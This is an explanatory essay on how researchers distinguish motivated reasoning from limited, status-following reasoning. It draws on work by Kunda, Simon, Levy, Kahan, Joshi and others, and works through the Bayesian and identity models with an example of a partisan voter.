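# Telling motivated reasoning apart from limited reasoning that follows social status

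## Motivated reasoning, bounded rationality and status: the basic ideas

People's beliefs about matters of fact often match those of their group or of people they admire, or fit their flattering picture of themselves. Researchers in psychology, economics and political science offer two main explanations. One is motivated reasoning, in which people bend their reasoning towards a conclusion they want for reasons other than its truth. The other is that people have little time and information, so they use a speaker's status and group membership as a rough guide to who is right.

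Suppose a supporter of one American party tells an interviewer that the economy got worse while the other party held the White House, and everyone she respects says the same. Answers like hers are common in the University of Michigan's surveys of consumers, which produce an index of how people feel about the economy. The Republicans won an election in November 2024, and the economy barely had time to change between October and December. Over that period, the index fell from 91.4 to 70.9 among Democrats and rose from 53.6 to 81.6 among Republicans, as Axios reported in *Democrats are gloomy about the economy, and Republicans are optimistic* (2024).

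Party used to matter less to consumer sentiment. In the deep recession of February 2009, the two parties' supporters were less than five points apart, according to Axios' *Americans hate the 2026 economy* (2026); in April 2026 the gap was 55 points. The gap between the top and bottom thirds of the income scale is only 13 points, according to the newsletter article *Consumer Sentiment Isn't Politics, but Politics Is Reshaping It*. But party does not fully determine sentiment. The Republican index fell from 97.1 in February 2026 to 82 at the end of that summer under a Republican president, as Axios reported in *Republicans sour on the economy* (2026).

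The voter could have given her answer for several reasons. She may have lost a job and formed her view from that. She may dislike the other party and want it to have failed. She may have had no time to look up growth and wage figures, and relied on people who usually know more than she does. Agreeing with her friends may keep her welcome among them. Or she may not believe her answer, and have given it only to show support for her party. Her answer would be the same in each case, a problem researchers call observational equivalence.

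### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the first explanation its standard form in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She distinguished an accuracy motive, the wish to reach a true conclusion whatever it is, from a directional motive, the wish to reach one particular conclusion. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that both can be strong in the same person at once. The voter may sincerely want to know how the economy did and also hope that the answer embarrasses the other party. Most writers now speak of motivated reasoning only where the directional motive dominates.

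People think harder when they are motivated to be accurate. In several experiments that Kunda reviewed, subjects who were told they would have to justify their judgements to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. In some of this work the warning helped only if it came before the subjects saw the evidence, which suggests that it changed how they processed the evidence and not just how they presented themselves. But urging people to be accurate did not eliminate hindsight bias, the feeling that whatever happened was bound to happen. In one experiment, subjects who expected to justify themselves did worse than the rest because they let irrelevant details moderate their predictions. Kunda argues that trying harder helps only when a person has a better method available and recognises it as better.

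Kunda argued that directional motives do not let people believe whatever they please. People try to build a case that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they reach the conclusion they want only if they succeed. They search memory for facts and rules that support that conclusion, without noticing that the search is one-sided. Kunda described the result with a borrowed phrase, "illusion of objectivity".

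A study that Kunda ran with a colleague illustrates both the bias and the limit. The subjects read an article about caffeine and disease. Heavy coffee drinkers who read that caffeine promoted the disease found the article less convincing than others did, and so did light drinkers who read that caffeine protected against it. Both groups also listed fewer strengths in the research and rated its methods as less sound, but they rated the stronger parts of the method above the weaker parts. Heavy and light drinkers may have held different beliefs about caffeine beforehand, and Kunda conceded that such differences could explain the results of studies like this without motives. She added that the few researchers who tried to rule out the effect of prior beliefs got similar results.

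Kunda suggests that a wish may affect reasoning only by changing which question a person asks. The voter asks herself "Did they ruin the economy?" instead of "How did the economy do?", and then, out of ordinary habit, looks for evidence that they did. People look for confirming cases even when they have no wish to reach a particular answer. In one experiment, subjects read a long description of a person and later judged whether that person suited a particular job. Those considering an extravert's job recalled more extraverted behaviour, and those considering an introvert's job recalled more introverted behaviour, though neither group had any evident stake in the matter. Kunda left open whether wishes do more than this, for instance by driving a person to keep asking hostile questions about an unwelcome study until they find a reason to reject it.

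Most of this work dates from the 1970s and 1980s, before psychologists tightened their standards. Hutmacher and colleagues judge that later researchers have replicated the basic effect many times. Researchers still disagree about how often a motive produces it.

### Reasoning under limits

The second explanation goes back to the economist Herbert Simon. Traditional economic theory assumed that people know the relevant facts, rank every outcome consistently and can calculate which action is best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations when a choice is complex. He wanted a definition of rational behaviour that fit the information and computing capacity people actually have, and he counted the chooser's own limits among the constraints on a choice.

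Simon's example is a house sale. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The owner sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer that reaches it, instead of working out the whole range of possible future offers. Simon tried a similar shortcut on chess. From the middle of a game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves. By searching only for clearly won positions, he had to examine fewer than 100 of them. The phrase "bounded rationality", which means sensible reasoning under limits of time, memory, attention and information, came slightly later, in a 1957 book, according to the antitrust publisher Competition Policy International.

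The phrase has been used so loosely since then that it can excuse almost any error. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, object that infinitely many mental processes fit it, and they offer a stricter version. A resource-rational model is a formal model of a reasoner who makes the best use of limited computing power. The modeller first lists the mental operations available and what each costs, and then finds the method of thinking, h, that maximises

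E[value of the result of h] − E[cost of using h]

where E stands for the expected, or average, amount. The cost covers the time and attention that a person could have spent on something else. Suppose that asking a well-informed friend gives the voter an 80% chance of being right about the economy, and that an evening with the official statistics would give her 95%. The evening is worth spending only if those 15 percentage points matter more to her than whatever else she would do with it. Since one vote rarely decides an election, they may well not.

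Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have mostly settled which shortcuts people use, and they don't assume that anyone does this calculation in their head. They offer the model as a way to turn assumptions about mental limits into testable predictions, and say it is too early to know how close people come to the ideal. Results so far are mixed. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (2025) found that online chess players think longer when further thought has more to offer, and that they allow for the time this uses up. In simple visual tasks, however, people gather more evidence before deciding than the best trade-off requires.

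### Prestige, dominance and self-image

A voter can save effort by asking a well-informed friend, but only if the voter can tell who is well informed. One possible cue is social status, which is the respect, deference or rank that others give a person. Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*, divided status into prestige, which is deference that people give freely, and dominance, which is rank that a person holds by force or the threat of force.

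*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the difference with two company heads. Business leaders travel to Nebraska to ask the investor Warren Buffett for advice. Henry Ford II, who led the Ford company from 1945 to 1980, humiliated his employees and reminded those who contradicted him that his name was on the building. Both men had enormous influence. Cheng and colleagues also put strangers together for a group task and had them rate one another. Members who impressed others and members who intimidated them both gained influence over the group, but people liked only those who impressed them. One person can have both kinds of rank. A teacher, for example, may frighten some pupils and earn the admiration of others.

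A threatening boss can make an employee agree aloud, but the threat gives her no reason to think the boss is right. Prestige often does give people a reason to believe someone. Jiménez and Mesoudi explain in *Prestige-biased social learning* that competence is hard to judge directly, so people may rely on indirect signs, such as how much attention others pay to someone. A newcomer who listens to the person everyone else listens to will often learn something.

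Henrich and Gil-White argued that learners also flatter the people they copy, to stay close to them. Cheng and colleagues describe followers who move their own opinions towards those of a prestigious person and who, to win favour, also go along with that person's wishes when they disagree. Both accounts rest on a theory about human evolution, but one can accept that followers both adopt a prestigious person's opinions and try to win favour without accepting the theory.

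Self-image is a person's own view of their ability and worth. The voter may want to keep her friends' respect. She may also want to keep thinking of herself as someone who votes sensibly, and she would still want this if nobody ever learned her answer. Hutmacher and colleagues consider a belief's importance to the self the best available guide to how strongly people will defend it. They also note, as a difficulty, that similar biases appear in abstract learning tasks that have no bearing on anyone's self-image.

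### Bayes's rule

There is an exact way to say how far a respected friend's opinion ought to move the voter. Bayesian updating means revising a probability by Bayes's rule, which is simplest in terms of odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives a claim before seeing new evidence. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior is the probability the person gives the claim after seeing the evidence.

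Suppose the voter starts out undecided about whether the economy got worse, so her prior odds are 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. Then a friend with a good record on such matters says that it did. If the friend would say so 80% of the time when the economy had got worse and 20% of the time when it had not, the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, which is 4. The voter's odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If the friend instead said this about every government of the other party, whether or not the economy had got worse, the ratio would be 1 and the voter should stay at 50%.

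Her earlier opinions enter the rule through the prior, and her trust in the speaker enters through the likelihood ratio. The rule has no term for what she would like to be true.

### Motives, mistakes and useful beliefs

People with no stake in a question make mistakes too, so a departure from Bayes's rule doesn't by itself show that someone is reasoning from a motive. Suppose two friends tell the voter that the economy got worse, and both are repeating the same broadcast. If she counts them as independent witnesses, she multiplies her odds by 4 twice and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. The correct answer is still 80%, so she is overconfident, but only because she counted one broadcast twice.

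Motives can also bias beliefs when each step of the updating looks correct. A voter who reads only about factory closures may revise her beliefs properly after every report and still end up badly misled, because she forgets that she chose the reports. Hutmacher and colleagues discuss a proposal that motives never affect the final change of belief, and that all the bias comes from how people select and judge information beforehand. If so, a person's reasoning can be motivated even when the final update is perfectly Bayesian.

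Researchers also disagree about whether Bayes's rule is the right standard. Some hold that a person with well-founded views may reasonably look harder for flaws in evidence against those views. Others reply that the quality of a study does not depend on whether the reader likes its result. Hutmacher and colleagues observe that experiments cannot settle this, since it concerns how people ought to reason. They also raise the more practical worry that weighing new evidence against old is only as sound as the way the person acquired the old evidence. Bayes's rule specifies how to get from a prior to a posterior, but it does not test whether the prior was formed carefully.

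A badly supported belief can also serve a person's interests. Self-confidence helps people persuade others and persist after failure, whether or not the facts justify it. There are limits, since an athlete who overrates her talent will soon get race results that contradict her. Kunda warned that comforting illusions become dangerous once people act on them, as when someone plays down the early signs of skin cancer.

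The voter runs little risk of that kind, because being wrong about the economy does her almost no harm, and she benefits from her friends' goodwill. Agreeing with them may therefore be sensible in the practical sense. But if they would welcome her opinion just as warmly whether it was true or false, their approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about the economy.

Her friends' reputation and their approval therefore push her towards the same belief for different reasons. If she follows them because people with their reputation tend to be right, she is treating status as evidence. If she leans towards their view because holding it protects or raises her own standing, status is an incentive. The legal scholar Dan Kahan uses the term "identity-protective cognition" for judging evidence in this way to keep one's place in a valued group.

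## How status can change a belief

The voter who agrees with her respected friends about the economy may be using their reputation as evidence, or she may want their approval. A third possibility is that she thinks of herself as a member of a party and has drifted towards what its members typically believe. These processes start from different information and would lead her to change her mind in different circumstances.

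### Copying people whom others respect

Jiménez and Mesoudi use hunting to illustrate why learners rely on prestige. Large animals range widely and a hunter's catch depends partly on luck, so a beginner would have to follow many hunts to learn who is best. Chudek, Heller and colleagues (2012) describe easier methods. The beginner can look for accumulated signs of success, which might be wealth in one society and large yams in another. Or he can adopt the techniques and opinions of the person other learners defer to, a preference that Chudek and colleagues call prestige bias.

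If people treat deference as a sign of competence, they should rely on it most when they cannot judge success for themselves and when they are new to a field. Henrich and Gil-White also expected prestigious people to have influence outside their own field. A famous surgeon's view of inflation is weak evidence, but it has some value if general intelligence helps people succeed in both medicine and economics. Jiménez and Mesoudi therefore expect prestige to carry over to another field more where such general abilities exist, and where competence in that other field is hard to see.

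The shortcut works only if prestige goes to competent people, and the evidence from field studies is mixed. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, researchers had people rank photographs of hunters and then tested the hunters. Higher-ranked men shot more accurately, could pull harder on a bow and knew more animal calls, but their eyesight was no better. Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, men whom villagers named as important for their personal qualities did not know significantly more about medicinal plants. But 72% of nominations in that study went to holders of formal positions, and Jiménez and Mesoudi think the question did not separate prestige from power.

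Another Tsimane study found that good hunters earned respect but had no more influence than others when the community met to settle a dispute. Schooling and fluent Spanish did predict influence. The researchers suspected that respect for hunters was left over from a time when hunting mattered more. If so, prestige can remain linked to skills that are no longer useful. Some other studies measured only how skilled people seemed to their neighbours, who may assume that a respected person is skilled. Jiménez and Mesoudi conclude that nobody can yet say convincingly whether prestige and knowledge go together.

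### Levy's defence of deference

In *Bad Beliefs* (2022), the philosopher Neil Levy applies the idea of status as evidence to beliefs that look plainly irrational, such as the rejection of climate science, evolution and vaccines. He calls a belief bad if it conflicts with the view of the relevant experts even though the public can easily find out what the experts think or why. He argues that people mostly arrive at bad beliefs by responding rationally to the evidence they have.

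The argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of evidence. First-order evidence bears directly on a question, as a candidate's record bears on whether to vote for her. Higher-order evidence is evidence about evidence, and most of it consists of other people's opinions. Levy imagines a voter who knows nothing about the candidates but has a well-informed, compassionate friend who is voting Green. The friend's choice gives the voter good reason to think the Green candidate has good policies. Levy thinks psychologists have counted only first-order evidence, and so have mistaken sensible deference for a failure to reason.

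One of Levy's examples is the ballot order effect, the tendency of candidates near the top of a ballot to win extra votes. Psychologists and philosophers often cite it as proof that people respond to irrelevant cues. Levy replies that people usually put the best or most important things first, so a voter may reasonably read the order as a recommendation. He adds that the effect matters only among voters who find the choice difficult. This reading gives voters too much credit in places where officials draw lots for the order, since the top position is then a matter of chance. But a voter who doesn't know this could still be reasoning sensibly from a false assumption.

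Levy holds that people defer selectively. They give weight to majorities and to successful people, but they ignore the majority on a technical question if the experts disagree with it. They discount a speaker who has a motive to deceive them. They also trust people who share their values more than they trust ideological opponents, which is how group membership affects their reasoning.

Suppose a scientist announces that a vaccine is safe. One listener thinks the scientist would say so 90% of the time if the vaccine were safe and 30% of the time if it were not, so her likelihood ratio is 3. Her neighbour has heard from trusted friends that the manufacturer pays the scientist, and thinks the scientist would say so 90% of the time either way. The neighbour's ratio is 1, so the announcement should not change the neighbour's belief about the vaccine. The two listeners can differ in this way even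 if neither wants a particular answer. Levy compares people like the neighbour to a tourist who reads the tourist office's map correctly but gets lost because pranksters have altered it.

If Levy is right, people's beliefs should respond to information about who is reliable, and being watched should make no difference. He therefore wants policymakers to clean up the evidence people encounter, for example by making it harder for non-experts to pass themselves off as experts. He does not want people to think for themselves about technical questions, because without training they risk losing knowledge they would have had by deferring to experts.

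The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi accepts part of this in *Socially Motivated Belief and Its Epistemic Discontents*. The paper describes Native American communities that prepared corn with an alkaline solution, which releases niacin and so prevents the disease pellagra. When asked why they did this, people usually said only that it was the custom. Following it kept them healthy long before anyone knew the chemistry. But Joshi points out that dictators, religious authorities and intellectuals have also had high status while holding unfounded beliefs, and that people who deferred to them went wrong.

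Joshi doubts that anyone can safely defer to a political party. If you know an American's views on abortion and the minimum wage, you can guess their views on guns and climate change fairly well, although the arguments on these subjects have little in common. A partisan who follows her side on all of them has to suppose that the other side is somehow wrong about many unrelated questions. Groups also filter evidence. Joshi imagines drawing ten marbles from the top of an urn and getting eight blue ones, which suggests that most of the marbles are blue. Then you learn that someone had weighted the red marbles with iron and shaken the urn, so the red ones would have sunk and your sample is skewed. A partisan's evidence about the economy is skewed in the same way if her friends keep quiet whenever they read good economic news.

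These objections are more about whether deference leads to the truth than about whether people defer for the reasons Levy gives. A voter who doesn't know that her friends are filtering the news may still be making good use of what she hears. Another of Joshi's examples is a bigger problem for Levy. Someone has to choose among several oracles, only one of whom is reliable, and picks one because he likes the architecture of her temple. He may then treat everything she tells him as evidence, but he didn't choose her for her accuracy. People may similarly choose which sources to trust because they enjoy the company of others who trust those sources.

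### Rewards for holding a belief

In Kahan's theory of identity-protective cognition, people accept or dismiss evidence according to what their group already believes. Kahan (2017) adds in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* that the people best at avoiding misconceptions about science are also the most polarised on the issues that provoke this way of reasoning.

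Kahan's standard illustration is an experiment from the 1950s. Researchers showed students from two rival colleges a film of a football game between their teams and asked them to judge the referee's disputed calls. Each group thought the referee was right when he favoured their team and wrong when he favoured the other. In Scientific American's *The Meaning of Scientific "Truth" in the Presidential Election*, Kahan points to the students' incentives, since nothing bad could happen to a student who misjudged the referee, but one who sided against the team risked losing friends.

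Climate change gives ordinary citizens a similar incentive. In *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, Joshi imagines a citizen named Susan who thinks man-made climate change is bunk. The wrong climate policy may do enormous damage, and Susan will suffer some of it, but her opinion has almost no effect on which policy society adopts. Suppose a bad policy would cost her $10,000 over her lifetime, and there is one chance in ten million that her vote decides the matter. Then her mistake costs her a tenth of a cent on average. But if she changed her mind, she could lose the trust of her friends, family or congregation.

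If the millions of people who face the same choice all make it as Susan does, the country may fail to agree on a danger that threatens everyone. Kahan still calls the habit "perfectly rational" for the individual, because no one person can prevent that outcome by being better informed.

According to Joshi, people are likely to form beliefs in this way when being wrong does them almost no harm, other people closely watch what they believe, and the evidence is too complicated to check easily. Beliefs about the economy under the other party meet all three conditions, but beliefs about which house to buy do not, because the buyer suffers from her own mistakes. The economist Robin Hanson, in a passage collected under the title *Belief Signaling*, compares beliefs to clothes, which people choose for warmth in a harsh climate but mainly for appearance in mild weather.

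Susan's friends can only observe what she says and does, so she could agree aloud and keep her real opinion private. Joshi gives several reasons why she would end up believing what she says instead. People are fairly good at spotting insincerity, and getting caught may harm her. Keeping track of who is in the room is tiring. Saying one thing and thinking another is also uncomfortable, especially for someone who likes to see herself as honest.

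Joshi observes that most people could not make themselves believe that 2 + 2 = 5, even for a billion dollars. Susan's incentives affect her belief by biasing her search for evidence without her noticing. She never decides to become a sceptic in order to fit in.

The philosopher Daniel Williams offers a more general version in *Socially adaptive belief* (2021). He argues that people sometimes form beliefs based on unconscious expectations about how others will react, and that others often reward unfounded beliefs and punish reasonable ones. In *The Social Roots of Irrationality* (2022), an essay for a Cardiff University blog, he divides such beliefs into two kinds. People benefit from spreading some of them, such as an inflated view of their own talents or a low opinion of a rival group. Others show what sort of person someone is and where their loyalties lie. The voter's opinion of the economy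 could belong to both kinds. Her party gains if the opinion spreads, and it shows her friends that she is on their side even if it doesn't.

The philosopher Eric Funkhouser focuses on beliefs that display loyalty. *A tribal mind* (Funkhouser, 2020) treats religious belief and climate change denial as signals in the biological sense, like a peacock's tail. A signal is something that evolution, culture, learning or design has shaped to convey information to a receiver and change what the receiver does. On his website, *The Signaling Mind*, Funkhouser explains that he developed this view from the biologist Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. He noticed that a belief can benefit its holder even when nobody else adopts it, because people treat us differently once they know what we think.

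Only some beliefs can signal a person's loyalties. Other people learn little about those loyalties from a belief about the best route home, and they rarely discuss it. Funkhouser (2021), in *Evolutionary psychology, learning, and belief signaling*, expects to find signals among beliefs that people hold for a long time, share and talk about. Joshi adds that an odd belief can be a better signal than an obvious one. Anyone will agree that chairs are for sitting on, so agreeing doesn't show whose side a person is on.

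If people hold a belief for its rewards, it should weaken when their group stops caring about it, when they join a group that rewards the opposite view, or when being wrong starts to harm them. Better information alone should do little. Funkhouser accepts that the harm sets a limit. He notes in *Thoughts for Sale* (2022) that doubts about Covid may please a person's friends but may also lead that person to refuse a vaccine. The theory does not imply that people will accept any amount of harm to fit in, and testing it requires knowing roughly how large the harm and the rewards are.

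### Group membership as a mental shortcut

Group membership can also slant a person's beliefs without offering a reward or supplying evidence. Bonomi, Gennaioli and Tabellini (2021) model this in *Identity, beliefs, and political conflict*. In their model, a political conflict draws attention to one division in society, such as between rich and poor or between religious and secular people. Voters then identify with their own side, and their beliefs move towards the stereotype of that side.

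A stereotype in this sense exaggerates whatever sets a group apart. Most Dutch people are not remarkably tall, but the Dutch are taller on average than most other nations, so people picture a typical Dutch person as very tall. Someone who thinks of herself as a member of a party may do the same with the party's opinions. In simplified form:

belief = own estimate + θ × (average belief in own group − average belief in the opposing group)

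where θ, the Greek letter theta, measures how strongly identification distorts belief. Suppose the voter's reading of the news gives her a 60% probability that the economy got worse. Members of her party put it at 60% on average and members of the other party at 40%, and θ is 0.5. She will end up at 70%, because half of the 20-point gap gets added to her own estimate. Now suppose that politics comes to turn on a quarrel between town and country, and that the averages on the two sides of that quarrel are 52% and 50%, with her side at 52%. She drops to 61%, although she has learned nothing new about the economy.

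The voter in this model makes a mistake that one would expect from a mind that uses vivid types to save effort. She moves further from the opposing group's view just because the news has drawn attention to it, which Bayes's rule does not justify. She does not want the economy to have done badly, and nobody rewards her for thinking that it did. Unlike Levy's voter, she is not using her group as a source of evidence.

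Bonomi and colleagues predict from this that when cultural issues become more prominent, people should disagree more about culture and less about taxes and welfare, and their views on separate issues should line up more closely. An economic shock that hurts conservative voters may even lead them to demand less redistribution, if it makes them identify with their cultural group instead of their class. American surveys support some of these predictions. According to Bocconi University, religious respondents feel closer to Catholics and Christian fundamentalists than secular respondents do, and the researchers found no similar division by class in recent years. Economic classes have come to disagree more about culture and less about redistribution, while cultural groups have come to disagree more about both.

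Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini (2026) report further support for the model. Conflict between groups amplified their existing disagreements. When a division stopped being prominent, people's beliefs moved away from those of the groups it had defined, and some people switched between the conservative and progressive sides. Kahan's theory could accommodate some of this, because a group in conflict may also reward loyalty more. A more distinctive prediction of the model is that the slant should grow with the distance between the two groups' average beliefs.

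Politicians can exploit the shortcut. Gennaioli and Tabellini, in *Identity Politics*, add parties that spread stereotypes to persuade voters, and assume that people are more receptive to messages from the party with historical ties to their group. Even in this model, a party can persuade a voter who has no wish to believe what it tells her.

### Which of these are motivated reasoning

Motivated reasoning overlaps with the idea that people's beliefs follow status, though researchers sometimes treat the two as rival explanations. Friends' approval gives people a reason to want a conclusion whether or not it is true, so anyone who leans towards a belief because it protects her standing is engaged in motivated reasoning. Joshi uses Kunda's account of motivated reasoning to explain how Susan convinces herself, and Williams has defended the idea that partisans reason in this way.

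Status can change a belief by serving as a reward or as evidence. A voter who uses her friend's reputation as evidence wants to know how the economy did, so she should drop the belief if she learns that the friend has been guessing, but a voter who wants her friend's approval has no such reason to drop it. Like using reputation as evidence, Bonomi and colleagues' shortcut is not motivated reasoning, though it has little to do with anyone's reputation and is harder to defend as sensible.

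Writers on both sides use the word "rational", so it does not distinguish the two explanations. Levy uses it to mean that people respond properly to their evidence. Kahan calls identity-protective cognition rational in the sense that it serves the interests of the person who does it. Both could be right about the same voter if the evidence and the rewards in her circle favoured the same belief.

Even the distinction between evidence and reward is unclear when a person has learned a habit from past approval. A girl whose parents praise her whenever she repeats what the pastor says might, thirty years later, find pastors convincing on most subjects. She expects no praise for agreeing with them and has no wish for them to be right. Her trust came from rewards, but it now looks just like the deference Levy describes. Funkhouser thinks most beliefs that serve as signals got that function from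 culture or individual learning, so cases like hers may be common.

If her parents had praised her mainly for being right, the same training would have taught her to recognise reliable people, and her habit would lead her to fairly accurate beliefs.

Someone who agrees with her friends because she expects their approval should begin to change her views once the approval stops. Someone who agrees out of habit should change more slowly. If a researcher removes the audience for only half an hour, the person with the habit may therefore keep her views and look the same as someone who cares only about the truth.

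### Reasoning without an audience

In the online essay *Why Motivated Reasoning?*, the researcher John Wentworth disputes the popular explanation that motivated reasoning evolved because it helped people negotiate. He describes playing the computer game Civilization at ten in the evening, when he knows he should get ready for bed. He tells himself that this turn is not a natural stopping point and that losing half an hour of sleep won't hurt, even though he has nobody to persuade. He also notes that people often invent excuses when an apology would plainly do more for their standing. The social explanation does fit some cases, such as a man who is two hours late to collect his partner and convinces himself that he had a good reason.

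Wentworth suggests that people have two systems for evaluating plans. The older one is short-sighted and favors whatever will feel good soon. The newer one considers the long term, including reputation. The short-sighted system proposes thoughts to the rest of the brain and keeps those that allow an enjoyable activity to continue, and some of those thoughts are excuses. On this view, motivated reasoning is an accidental result of having both systems in one brain. It brings no benefit of its own, and there has not been time for evolution to correct it.

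Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how the brain produces motivation, replied that motivated reasoning needs no special explanation. He compares it to humans' inability to fly, since nobody asks why evolution failed to remove that. In his view, the brain plans by searching for thoughts that seem good. This generally works very well, but when a possibility is unpleasant, people sooner or later discover that they can just stop thinking about it. Anxiety partly protects them by forcing their attention back to certain problems. Byrnes also doubted Wentworth's assumption that other mammals don't engage in motivated reasoning, since it is hard to see how anyone would find out whether a mouse does.

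Another reader raised a problem for Wentworth's two planners. Gamblers overrate their next lottery ticket and competitors overrate their chances of winning, but neither seems to gain anything soon from the mistake unless they enjoy the belief itself. Byrnes's version explains these cases more easily, because on his account a pleasant thought needs no further reward.

Neither writer offers experiments, and Wentworth's examples come mostly from introspection. The examples also count against some social theories more than others. A trait that evolved for dealing with other people could still operate when a person is alone, much as a fear of snakes operates in a city flat. Wentworth anticipates this kind of reply and objects that nobody would have predicted the late-night game from the social theory. Levy argues in *Showing our seams*, a reply to Funkhouser, that some beliefs are signals to oneself,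 which would mean that even the solitary player has an audience. But the example is awkward for Williams, because the player seems to want only comfort, and Williams holds that the older tradition of explaining self-deception by its comforts is largely mistaken.

The exchange means that the voter's bias may come from a motive even if it persists in private. She may enjoy thinking that the other party failed even when she has no hope of impressing anyone.

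## Why different explanations predict the same answer

A researcher who suspects the voter of reasoning from a motive usually has nothing to go on but her answers. Adding one term to Bayes's rule shows why answers rarely settle the matter:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio × motive factor

The motive factor measures how much a person's wish to believe or reject a claim shifts the odds she gives it. It is 1 if she does not mind what the answer is, above 1 if she leans towards the claim because she wants to believe it, and below 1 if she leans away because she wants to reject it.

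Mayraz (2011), in *Priors and Desires*, derived a factor of this kind from a few assumptions, such as that wishes cannot shift beliefs about which a person is already certain. In this model, a person's odds on event A over event B are

odds a disinterested person would give × e^(ψ × [f(A) − f(B)])

where f(A) and f(B) measure how well off the person would be in each case, and ψ, the Greek letter psi, measures optimism. An optimist has a positive ψ and overrates whatever would benefit her. A pessimist has a negative ψ, and someone whose ψ is zero is a realist. Mayraz points out that the extra term occupies exactly the place that the likelihood ratio has in Bayes's rule. An optimist therefore holds the same beliefs as a realist who has received one more piece of good news.

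Suppose a person has prior odds of a, gives the evidence a likelihood ratio of b, and has a motive that multiplies the odds by m. Their final odds are a × b × m. A researcher who knows only the final odds cannot distinguish this person from someone with no motive who either had prior odds of a × m or gave the evidence a likelihood ratio of b × m.

Asking for her opinion before she sees the evidence helps, because the researcher can then divide her final odds by her prior odds. The result is b × m, and the researcher still doesn't know how much of it is the weight of the evidence and how much is the wish. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning*, write that judging whether a person updated correctly requires knowing how strong the evidence really was. They cite a formal treatment that Little published the same year. Someone who is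 confident in a claim because she wants it to be true responds to news much as she would if she had good earlier evidence for it.

### Four ways to end up at 50%

Suppose the voter reads an economist's report that the economy improved while the other party was in power, and the report has a likelihood ratio of 4. A reader who was 50% confident that the economy had improved should now be 80% confident. The voter says 50%. The table gives four ways she could have reached this stubborn-looking answer.

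| The voter's situation | Prior | Weight she gives the report | Further factor | After one report | After a second report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She doubted the claim beforehand | 20% | 4 | none | 50% | 80% |
| She does not trust the economist | 50% | 1 | none | 50% | 50% |
| She wants the claim to be false | 50% | 4 | motive factor of 1/4 | 50% | 50% if the wish acts again, 80% if not |
| A respected friend denies the claim | 50% | 4 | likelihood ratio of 1/4 for the denial | 50% | 80% |

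A prior of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, which the report multiplies by 4 to give even odds. A voter who does not trust the economist gives the report a ratio of 1, so her odds don't change. In the other two cases, the report raises the odds from even to 4 to 1, and then either a wish or a friend's opinion brings them back down.

The wish and the friend's denial can each divide the voter's odds by 4, so she reaches the same answer whether status acts as evidence or as a reward. She may not know which one influenced her.

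Suppose the economist then publishes a second report of the same strength, based on new data. The voter who doubted the claim beforehand and the voter whose friend denied it both move from even odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. The voter who distrusts the economist stays at 50%. The result for the voter with a wish depends on how wishes affect beliefs. In Mayraz's model, a wish shifts a person's beliefs once and she then gives later evidence its full weight, so this voter also moves to 80%. In *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020), people process each piece of news as if they had also received a signal in favour of what they want to believe. Such a voter divides the second report's weight by 4, as she did the first's, and stays at 50%.

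The voter's answer after the second report narrows the possible explanations. If she says 80%, she does not simply distrust the economist, and she does not have a wish that cancels each new report. But she may have had doubts beforehand, listened to her friend, or had a wish that acted only once. If she says 50%, she may distrust the economist or have a wish that cancels each report. It is also possible that her friend denied the second report too, or that she suspects the economist reused the old data, in which case the second report should hardly move her.

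More reports would help only a little in telling the explanations apart. After four of them, a voter who began at 20% should be above 98%, while a voter with a recurring wish would still be at 50%. But however many reports the economist published, a recurring wish would still look like distrust, and a wish that affected belief only once would still look like a low prior.

Checking whether a person's beliefs are consistent with one another doesn't reveal wishful thinking either. Mayraz imagines a manager whose company is attempting a merger. Whether the merger succeeds and whether it matters for her promotion are independent. She gains if it matters and succeeds, and loses if it matters and fails. With a certain degree of optimism, she puts the chance of success at two in three. When she learns that the merger does matter for her promotion, she raises this to four in five. Bayes's rule requires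 this change because her wish had already led her to believe that success and importance go together. It looks irrational to an outsider because the news has no bearing on whether the merger will succeed.

### Showing two groups the same evidence

Most experiments on politically motivated reasoning compare how two groups judge the same information. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty mixed evidence about whether it deters crime. People on each side rated the research that agreed with them more highly, and the two sides ended up further apart. In 2003, Geoffrey Cohen told people which party supported a welfare policy. Some endorsed a policy they would otherwise have opposed, because their own party supported it.

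*The case for partisan motivated reasoning* (Williams, 2023) describes a similar experiment in which Kahan and colleagues asked people to judge identical behaviour by protesters. Liberals and conservatives disagreed about whether the protesters had obstructed and threatened pedestrians, and their judgements depended on whether the researchers had described the protest as anti-abortion or pro-gay rights.

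The psychologist Peter Ditto and colleagues combined 51 experiments of this type, with more than 18,000 participants, in a meta-analysis published in 2019. In every study, liberals and conservatives evaluated virtually identical information that either suited or challenged their politics. The topics included gun control, abortion, immigration, taxes and the behaviour of presidents. Both sides rated information more favourably when it suited them, and to a similar degree. The average correlation between whether the information suited people and how well they rated it was about 0.25, which means that suiting their politics accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in ratings. Ditto and colleagues note in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* that most of the original researchers had not set out to compare liberals with conservatives, so they are less likely to have picked topics that would produce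 similar bias on both sides.

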